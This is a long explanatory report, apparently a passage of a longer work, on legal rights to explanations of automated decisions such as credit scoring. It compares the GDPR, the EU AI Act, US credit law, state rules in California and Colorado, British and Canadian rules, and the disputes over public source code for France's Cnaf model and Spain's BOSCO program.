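The delay is another weakness. The EU Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had first agreed with CK, and a court in Vienna still had to decide what she should get. Few people would go through this for a phone contract at €10 a month, although other applicants can now rely on the ruling.

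### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These rights could still change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Legislators have since adopted the changes to the AI Act, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes as one strand of the package. The proposed GDPR amendments are in a separate part. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the parts outside the AI Act are still going through the legislative process, and an agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

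Under one proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make Article 22 easier to satisfy but would leave the duty to explain in place. Another proposal would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might use this against an applicant who wanted to know the logic behind its refusal for a lawsuit. The proposal would not change the words "the logic involved", which the judges interpreted.

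### Decisions with a person in the chain

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that the article still applies if a clerk simply approves whatever the computer proposes, because the clerk needs the training and authority to depart from the proposal. But according to a widespread view, a genuine review of each case does take the decision outside the article, even if the reviewers are inclined to trust the machine.

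The refused applicant missed the threshold by 2 points. If her bank lets a clerk reconsider everyone who narrowly fails, and the clerk actually reviews her file, the bank could argue that it owes her no explanation under the GDPR. An applicant who scored −11 and whose file no clerk opened would be entitled to one.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, largely removes this difference. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application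 after automated processing must tell her that it used such processing and that she has a right to a human assessment.

These rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They apply to individuals through the national laws that implement the directive, and generally cover consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages or business loans. The duty to explain again concerns "logic", but a comprehensible explanation of an assessment is a summary of that logic. Courts will probably look to the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment to decide what the duty requires, since the wording is so similar.

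The directive is now the most useful of the three laws for someone refused an ordinary bank loan, because she doesn't have to prove that no human played a real part in the decision. It won't help people outside consumer credit, such as a job applicant ranked by software, or CK if her phone contract included no credit.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Whether the AI Act applies depends more on the type of system. It wouldn't cover the loan model if a programmer had written every rule by hand, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules set by people. A model that learned its weights from past loans is more likely to be covered. Annex III lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness.

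*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three layers of duties for high-risk systems. Providers must write technical documentation, mainly for authorities, that covers the system's design, logic and parameters. This duty comes closest to full disclosure. Providers must also give deployers instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities and limits, because Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A bank that bought the loan model as a sealed product would learn from the instructions what a score of −2 meant and when not to rely on it, but Article 13 doesn't entitle the bank to the source code or the weights.

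Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a deployer that bases a decision about a person on the output of a system listed in Annex III must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

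Article 86 covers the system's role in the decision, so it extends to the steps around the model. If the municipality that was considering a recruitment tool adopted it, a rejected candidate could use Article 86 to find out whether a recruiter had assessed her.

The European Parliament added the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act in 2023; neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained it. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected people. They argue that it must reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR, since otherwise the legislators would have added nothing, and that it covers in principle any use of a system that is capable of substantially influencing the result. This reading is generous, because the recital to Article 86 refers to decisions based mainly on the system's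 output. Wendehorst is also not a neutral reader, since she had proposed such rights in an earlier opinion.

They also consider how a deployer might try to avoid the duty under Article 86. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, and they think Article 86 doesn't apply if the provider's system as a whole qualifies for this exemption. But a bank that uses a high-risk system could not avoid the duty by claiming that it gave the output little weight in one case.

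Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A refused loan applicant would therefore usually rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 should matter more to people such as a job candidate who is ranked by software but rejected by a manager.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities companies needed to comply were late. For the uses in Annex III, the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. Article 13 is in Section 2, so providers of credit-scoring systems do not yet have to give deployers the instructions it requires.

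Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states that the amendment leaves the dates of other duties unchanged.

In practice, Article 86 probably does not apply to any system yet. It concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, has been postponed. A lawyer for the applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already part of the law.

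Under the transitional rule in Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's bans are an exception. "Operators" includes deployers, so read literally, the rule exempts deployers of every credit-scoring system in use today from Article 86 unless the system's design changes in this way.

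Article 86 therefore probably has no practical effect until 2 December 2027. The delay could be longer, with no fixed end, for a system that a private bank already uses and leaves largely unchanged. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the systems they use into line. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed, so even if Article 86 applied sooner, many people would not know they had a reason to ask for an explanation.

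Reactions to the delay depend on what people thought of the original duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the Act too demanding and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real because they mostly postpone the duties. For an affected person, the delay matters more than the unchanged wording because it determines whether she can use the right at all.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

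The Act does not name a method for producing the explanations Article 86 requires, so deployers have to choose one. Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank methods by how well they fit. From 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods, they selected ten, each cited by at least ten of the surveys. All ten work on any model without access to its internals. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The following table gives their ratings for LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals.

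| Property | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that matter | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Leaves out only inputs that don't matter | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Is short | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gives detail | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To connect these ratings with the law, one of the three researchers, a lawyer, worked out whom each article addresses, what its explanation is about, and whether it is due before or after a decision. The team then classed each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for that article. A formula combines the ratings of the properties an article calls for into a compliance score between 0 and 1, taking into account whether the method suits the task. For example, a chart of how a model treats income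 on average might suit a provider's instructions for use, but it wouldn't explain why one applicant was refused.

The result depends heavily on how the lawyer interprets the text. If Article 86 requires faithfulness above all, SHAP has the best ratings in the table. If "clear" means short, anchors do better. The Act does not say how to weight these qualities, and another lawyer might weight them differently.

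The ratings are also the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The researchers first asked ChatGPT for estimates, then checked them against the literature and changed every one. They say the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set, and warn that a high compliance score does not prove legal compliance. They didn't rate inherently interpretable models or ways of presenting an explanation, so a bank can't use the scores to decide whether to publish its formula instead.

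Some ratings are hard to reconcile with other evidence. SHAP gets the top rating for leaving out only inputs that don't matter, at least when software calculates its values exactly. Yet it can give the refused applicant's income a value of 0 even though a higher income would have got her the loan. Its rating of 4 for resisting manipulation also seems too high, because researchers have built a discriminating model whose SHAP explanations looked harmless.

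Counterfactuals are the only form of explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested under the GDPR. However, DiCE, a method for generating them, gets the lowest rating for stability because two similar applicants may receive quite different advice. Günther and colleagues argue that their Explanation Cards could help organisations meet some of the AI Act's duties. The loan card addresses DiCE's instability by stating how far its advice holds, but neither the court's judgment nor Article 86 of the AI Act expressly requires a lender to add that information.

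## Legal duties to explain outside the European Union

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, about four decades before the GDPR took effect. General rules on automated decisions came later. Britain inherited its rules from the GDPR and amended them in 2025, Canada has a directive for its federal departments, and businesses in California and Colorado must follow new state rules from 1 January 2027. All of these laws require only a summary of the decision logic, which can range from a list of data categories to an account of how the system processed one person's data.

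### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to tell refused applicants why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, implements the Act through Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the duty to give reasons is meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they must explain themselves, and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit.

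A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so "You did not reach the required score" is not enough.

The official interpretation of these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. A lender that relies on a post hoc explanation therefore breaks the rules if the explanation lists the wrong factors. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

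Under the interpretation, a lender can choose its reasons with either of the two comparisons with average points described earlier, or with any other method that gives substantially similar results. SHAP clearly qualifies if the model only adds up points, because SHAP values computed against the same group of applicants equal the gaps between the applicant's points and the average. For the refused applicant's income, both methods give +6 compared with applicants who only just passed. They may differ on debt and missed payments, because the bank counted the whole further deduction of 6 under missed payments, whereas SHAP can divide it between the two. The interpretation does not define how far results can differ and still be substantially similar.

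### A notice for the refused applicant

If the applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment had applied to a US bank, she might have received this notice:

In the United States, a rejected loan applicant is entitled to the lender's principal reasons, such as missed payments or amount of debt. If the lender based its decision partly on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The lender must also tell the applicant that they can ask the bureau for a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The rejection notice must state that federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants, and name the agency that enforces this law.

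A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the paragraph about the credit bureau, assuming the bank bought the count of missed payments from the bureau. If the bank had also used a credit score from the bureau, it would have had to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. It would still have had to give its own reasons for the refusal.

The applicant could use the notice to discover that her missed payment was a clerical error. But the notice leaves out her score of −2, the pass mark of 0 and all the weights. She would not learn from it that the bank considered her income, that a debt of 10 would have been low enough, or that an income of 44 would have got her the loan even with the same debt and missed payment.

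The notice also omits the further deduction for having both a missed payment and a debt above 10. The bank could argue that it has named both inputs and need not explain how they work together. The applicant could reply that the bank scores the combination as a separate factor, which was probably a principal reason because it lowered her score by 6 points, while the missed payment by itself lowered it by only 4. Regulation B doesn't clearly support either argument. The bank could avoid the dispute by writing "a missed payment combined with a debt above 10".

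Regulation B includes a sample form with common reasons for the lender to tick, but a lender that ticks the nearest reason does not comply if that reason was not a factor it used. The form's "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is close to this case but does not fit it, because the bank's model subtracts the debt whatever the income, and the further deduction depends on a missed payment and a debt above 10, not on the ratio of debt to income.

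### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if it is too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate such explanations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

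The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with inaccurate and vague reasons for credit decisions. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts her income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

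The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The 2022 circular's own web page does not mention the withdrawal, so readers can easily mistake it for current guidance. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and made compliance easier, and that it was reducing its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

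Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars imposed no legal requirements. Applicants can no longer rely on the CFPB's explicit statement that complex algorithms do not excuse a lender from giving such reasons, or on its examples. A lender that refused an applicant because of her profession could now argue more confidently that "insufficient projected income" is an adequate reason to give, but it would still have to explain how that reason matches the factor it actually scored.

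The CFPB has also changed Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs, reports an October 2026 lawsuit over the removal or narrowing of three protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal concerned policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The bureau did not propose ending the duty to give reasons.

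Refused applicants can also sue to enforce the duty without the CFPB. In one case, with an opinion by Circuit Judge Tate, a couple sued a credit company for damages over the statement of reasons it owed them. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) notes that Congress extended the time limit for such lawsuits from two years to five.

### California's rules on automated decisions

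California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT). They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending, but only if the technology replaces human decision-making or nearly does. The rules do not apply if someone who understands the system's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

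Before using such a system, the business must explain in general terms how the system works, including which categories of personal information affect its output and how the business uses that output. Afterwards, a person can request information about the system's logic. The business must then give her enough information to understand how the system processed her information to produce an output about her. Its answer may include the parameters and the output, and must cover how the business used the output in its decision. The business may withhold trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its security or fraud protection.

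Suppose an employer's software automatically rejects a job candidate. The employer might tell her that the software combined her years of experience with a test result, gave her 62 points out of 100, and rejected everyone below 70. The employer could probably keep the exact weights secret. Naming only "employment history" and "test results" would not be enough, because she would not learn how the software used them.

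A refused loan applicant would probably get much less from these rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many automated systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy law has a limited scope. That law exempts much of the personal information that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so a Californian refused a loan would rely mainly on the federal notice.

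### Colorado's law and the dispute over data categories

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers credit and, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), data that California's rules exempt.

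The law applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. The technology doesn't have to learn from data, so the law, unlike the EU's AI Act, would cover the loan model even if a programmer had written every rule by hand. It would not apply if a clerk analysed the same figures in an ordinary spreadsheet.

Businesses must give notice that they use such technology, and can do so with a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of a refusal, they must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. They must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data it used. A business may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person that it has done so.

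When a bank uses AI to refuse an applicant, Colorado's amended AI law entitles the applicant to the categories of data used and to instructions for requesting the data itself. The applicant can have false data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, summarises the law more directly, as requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them.

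In *Making review rights usable*, a Contestability comment filed during the rulemaking, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that categories of data do not give a person grounds to challenge a decision. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record, question whether the employer applied the requirement properly, or dispute what it inferred from her experience.

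The loan applicant would have the same difficulty with "credit history and financial information". The federal notice is better because it identifies missed payments and debt, but it would still give less detail than Thornhill's example, which includes both the applicant's figure and the employer's requirement. To match that example, the bank would have to tell the applicant that it recorded one missed payment and a debt of 12, and that it makes a further deduction when an applicant has both a missed payment and a debt above 10.

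Under the statute, an applicant can ask for a human to review a decision where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output", but does not need the source code or weights. The statute does not expressly give the applicant those factors, so she may have to argue her case without knowing them.

The attorney general's rules could fill this gap. According to the law firm Ogletree, the August 2026 draft would require a business to be able to explain accurately the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Thornhill, commenting on a revised draft from October, still asked for reasons specific to each decision. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that parts of the October draft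 went beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve more months to comply.

Colorado has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. A lender's federal notice can also satisfy Colorado's disclosure duties if it contains everything Colorado requires. The notice above would not qualify, because it doesn't mention that a model scored the application or that the applicant can ask for a human review.

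### Britain after the 2025 Act

British data protection law still uses the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations needed one of three justifications to make a fully automated decision with significant effects. Now they can generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, confirms in *What goes into an explanation?* that the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

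The Court of Justice's judgment on the Austrian phone contract does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The ICO's guidance is therefore the most detailed official account of what an explanation should contain in Britain. It describes six types of explanation, which the following table applies to the loan model.

| Type of explanation | What the bank could tell the applicant |
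|---|---|
| Rationale | Her missed payment and high debt together took her score below the pass mark |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the model, and whom to contact for a human review |
| Data | Which figures the bank used for her income, debt and missed payments, and where it got them |
| Fairness | How the bank checked the model for bias |
| Safety and performance | How the bank tests the model's accuracy and reliability |
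| Impact | How the bank assessed the effects of its decisions on applicants |

Only the rationale explanation gives the reasons for the result. It should give the most significant "features, interactions, and parameters", which for this applicant would include the further deduction that the US notice can leave out. The other five types can also help her. She might find the clerical error through the data explanation, for example, and would learn from the responsibility explanation where to report it. But a bank could write several pages about its fairness checks and governance without telling her why it refused her.

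The ICO lets organisations choose which of the six types of explanation to give, depending on the decision and the audience. It links the rationale to challenging a decision and to getting a better result next time, so a bank would find it hard to justify leaving the rationale out of a refusal.

### Canada's federal directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions for federal departments or help officials make them. It would apply to a decision about a government benefit but not to one about a loan from a private bank. Departments assess each system and assign it one of four impact levels, from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact).

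The duty to explain increases with the level. At level I, a department can publish a general explanation of common results, for example on its website. At level II, it must explain a refusal to anyone who asks, and at levels III and IV it must include the explanation with the refusal. The explanation should cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the principal factors behind the decision. A US lender has to disclose less, because its duty covers the factors but not the output or the criteria.

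The directive reduces the burden for minor decisions without exempting them. Its weakness is that an applicant may disagree with the impact level a department assigns. Someone refused a small benefit she badly needs may have to ask for an explanation because the department classed the programme as moderate impact.

### How the duties compare

| Law | Trigger | Content | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
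| US credit law | Refusal of credit or certain other adverse decisions, with or without AI | Specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application; the lender may require a request for the reasons | Lawsuit within five years, or action by regulators |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Significant decision without real human involvement | How the system processed the person's data, and how the business used the output | General notice before use; the rest on request, normally within 45 days | Opting out or, in some cases, a human appeal; enforcement by state authorities |
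| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Adverse decision that an automated output materially influenced | The system's role and, on request, categories and sources of data; the attorney general's rules add detail | Notice before use; description within 30 days of the decision | Correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review; only the attorney general can enforce |
| Britain | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the logic involved | When collecting data, and on request, normally within a month | Human intervention; complaint to the ICO or a court claim |
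| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decision that a system makes or supports | The system's role, data, criteria and output, and the principal factors | Depends on the impact level | Existing appeals and court review |

Differences in what triggers each duty matter most when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose the bank treats a score of −2 as borderline, and a clerk with authority to approve the loan reviews the file and refuses the loan. In Britain, the safeguards for automated decisions would probably no longer apply, although the ICO still expects the bank to explain how the score informed the clerk's judgement. Colorado's law would still apply if the score had materially influenced the clerk.

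US credit law would require the bank to explain both steps. Under the official interpretation, when a score neither passes nor fails an applicant and a person then reviews the application and refuses it, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review. If the applicant's recent job change was one of the clerk's principal reasons for refusing her, the notice would have to list "recent change of employment" alongside the factors from the score.

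## Who receives the code and who receives a summary

People who have reason to examine a system's decision logic differ in what they can obtain and what they can do with it. When a bank refuses someone a loan, its notice goes to that person. Others may also have reason to examine the bank's logic, such as a journalist who suspects that the model treats some neighbourhoods unfairly, or a judge who has to settle a dispute about it.

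| Recipient | What they can usually obtain | What they can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A general description; sometimes the code of a government program | Looking for unfair rules, comparing a program with the law |
| Affected person | Reasons for the decision, and her own data | Correcting errors, contesting the decision |
| Deployer | Instructions, outputs and anything else in its contract | Using the system properly, explaining its decisions |
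| Auditor | Whatever the client or supplier agrees to show, often in confidence | Testing many cases, checking the supplier's claims |
| Regulator | Technical documentation and, in some cases, source code | Checking the whole system, ordering changes |
| Court | Evidence that it orders the parties to produce | Settling a dispute, sometimes ordering wider release |

Private companies rarely have to show the public more than a general description of how their systems make decisions. Governments have a weaker case for secrecy, because many of their computer programs apply laws that everyone is entitled to read.

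### A French model that selects people for checks

Under France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, anyone can request source code that a public body holds, with exceptions for matters such as public security and the detection of offences. A public body that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must also tell that person it has done so. If the person asks, it must provide a summary explaining which data and weights it applied to their case.

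Cnaf, the national family-benefits fund, uses a scoring model to choose which recipients its staff will check. For years it refused to release the version in use, arguing that fraudsters who knew the criteria could adjust their files. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of two older versions. Like the loan model, they were weighted formulas, so readers could see that a low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood all raised a person's score. Cnaf could truthfully have summarised the model as "identifying files with a high risk of error" without revealing any of these factors.

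On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code of its current model. La Quadrature du Net (2026) points out in a court filing that five days later the fund submitted a brief that still defended keeping its current code secret and did not mention the release. The case has been before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, since October 2024. ENAR's *Strategic litigation against the CNAF’s algorithm* (2026), a press release from a European anti-racism network, lists people who receive three or more benefits among those the algorithm apparently discriminated against.

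The question of discrimination remained open after publication. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal Cnaf study from 2025 had recognised discriminatory effects. Cnaf (2025) records that, before the new model's launch, a working group of the fund's ethics committee discussed why certain groups, such as single-parent families, were over-represented among the high scores.

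Readers can't measure this kind of effect from the code alone. The loan model has no input for family status, but if single parents miss payments more often than other applicants, the bank will refuse more of them. Someone with the formula could suspect this, but would need data on the applicants to show it.

### The code of BOSCO

BOSCO is a computer program the Spanish government uses to decide who gets a discount for vulnerable households on their electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details and receives a green or red flag, which it must follow. If the applicant doesn't meet the requirements, the program gives no reasons.

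Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, had built its own application to help people find out whether they qualified for the discount. According to an account published by the Italian university LUMSA, people used both programs and got different results, and BOSCO rejected some who were entitled to the discount, including widows and large families. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. Civio blamed the software, the complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals.

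Civio requested the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council refused the request but granted access to the technical specification and test results. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists a functional analysis and use cases among the documents the ministry supplied.

Such documents describe what a program is meant to do, so they won't reveal a programmer's mistake. Suppose the bank's specification correctly states that the further deduction of 6 applies to people with a missed payment *and* a debt above 10, but a programmer typed "or". An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and no missed payments should score 3 and get the loan, but the program would give him −3 and refuse him. Anyone who compared the specification with the bank's policy would find no error.

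In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned two lower-court rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judgment, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), holds that a functional explanation was not enough because people could not use it to check exactly whether the program followed the regulations. The judges added that an error in an automatic program is repeated across cases, and that no independent authority was making sure such programs worked correctly.

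The legal scholar Alejandro Huergo had defended the earlier rulings. He compares BOSCO to a calculator that applies fixed rules, and argues that someone who wants to correct a mistake doesn't need the code, just as they don't need access to an official's mind. Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, replies that a program that determines decisions in advance functions as a regulation, and that the state should publish it like one.

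Huergo has a point, since Civio found BOSCO's errors without the code. But comparing results reveals errors only in the cases people try, and an appeal corrects one refusal without fixing the program. According to Boix Palop, BOSCO was still wrongly refusing people years after Civio reported the problem. With the code, Civio could look for the cause of the known errors and for others that no applicant had noticed yet.

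### Canada's publication rule

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to release government-owned custom source code without waiting for a request. It exempts code that processes data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C, and code that access-to-information law would protect. Under the Government of Canada's draft checklist, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, departments that withhold code should publish their justification.

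Under this rule, a benefits lawyer could compare a program's conditions with the legislation, as Civio wanted to do, without first spending years in court. Departments also publish an impact assessment for each system, but a reader could not use that summary to find a mistyped condition.

The rule does not apply to products that a department licenses from a supplier. Even for custom software, the department needs the right to publish, and the Government of Canada's *Guide for Publishing Open Source Code* advises obtaining that right in the contract. The clause also mentions only source code, so a department could arguably withhold a trained model's weights.

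### Gaming the rules

A common reason for withholding decision logic is that people will game it by changing an input without changing what it stands for. If the refused applicant knew the bank's formula, she could ask her brother to take over 2 of her debt until the loan came through. Her recorded debt would fall to 10 and her score would rise to 6, so the bank would approve her, although she would still owe that 2 to her brother.

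There is good evidence that people manipulate a score when they know its formula. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied a poverty score that Colombia used to allocate welfare benefits. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, an unusual number of households scored just on the eligible side of the threshold. Real changes in poverty would not produce a jump at exactly that point. The researchers attribute the manipulation to local politics, so the people who misused the formula were among those the government had trusted with it, and keeping it from the public would not have stopped them.

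The objection has little force for BOSCO because the criteria were already in a published decree. It is stronger for Cnaf, since a dishonest claimant who knows which files attract checks also knows which ones staff tend to leave alone. The fund could limit this by selecting some files at random. Besides, few people would give up a job or move house to change their risk score. Cnaf published the new model in the month it came into use, which suggests that it considered the risk acceptable even while it defended secrecy in its brief.

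Known rules can also encourage people to do what the decision-maker wants. If the applicant actually pays off 2 of her debt, she gets the same 6 points as in the sham and probably becomes a safer borrower. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled people who can put effort into either real improvement or gaming. They showed that if some scoring rule can make the desired effort worthwhile without ever lowering the score for better results, a weighted sum can too. To choose the weights, the bank would need to know which inputs people can improve honestly and which they can more easily fake.

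The loan formula is clearly open to gaming because the further deduction starts abruptly once debt passes 10. The bank could phase in the deduction gradually and check for recent transfers of debt. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid smartphone users according to how a model scored their phone use. When the users knew the scoring rules, a model that accounted for how hard each input was to manipulate did better than an ordinary one. Secrecy is therefore not the only defence against gaming, but the alternatives take extra work and may make a model less accurate for people who do not game it.

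### Copying, privacy and security

Companies also worry that rivals will copy their models. If the bank published its formula, a competitor could start using it the next day. Secrecy only partly prevents copying, because researchers have made close copies of models by observing their outputs. They have also found that some explanations make copying much easier, so summaries carry this risk too. A single refusal letter reveals very little, but the risk grows when one person can collect many summaries.

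The argument is weaker for a government that has no competitors. Spain's Supreme Court accepted that copyright protected BOSCO's code, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, whereas the state had created BOSCO to carry out a public task. The judges added that the government could reduce any remaining risk by attaching conditions, such as a ban on other uses or a duty of confidentiality.

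A third concern is that disclosure may reveal personal data. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that some explanations can help an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a loan model, this could reveal that someone had once borrowed from the bank. Explanations that present similar past cases are riskier still, because they may show real records. A large network can memorise individual records, so it poses more risk than a model with four weights learned from thousands of borrowers, which retain almost nothing about any one of them. BOSCO's hand-written rules were not learned from anyone's data, and the Supreme Court found no applicants' personal data in the requested code.

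The Spanish government objected to releasing BOSCO's source code mainly on security grounds. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes a government report, accepted by the lower court, which warned that attackers who knew the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's systems or reach tax data. The Supreme Court did not deny that publication can make vulnerabilities more serious. But this is true of any program, so accepting it as sufficient reason to refuse access would have ended public access to source code. The judges wanted the risk weighed against the public interest in each case, and found that the government had not described BOSCO's risks specifically enough.

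They also argued that outside readers can find flaws early, and cited Radar COVID, a Spanish contact-tracing app whose code the government had published. This helps only if officials fix the flaws that outsiders report, and they had been slow to fix BOSCO's wrongful refusals. A more limited release might avoid much of the security risk. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the code that makes the decision. An attacker would learn little from the loan formula but could benefit from the code that connects the bank to a credit bureau. The Supreme Court did not need to consider the fallback because it granted the full request.

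### Tiered access

Another way to reduce these risks is tiered access, in which inspectors see the whole system and everyone else receives a summary that the inspectors can check. The EU Court of Justice adopted a version of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it required companies to submit disputed trade secrets to an authority or court. The EU's AI Act will also let market surveillance authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

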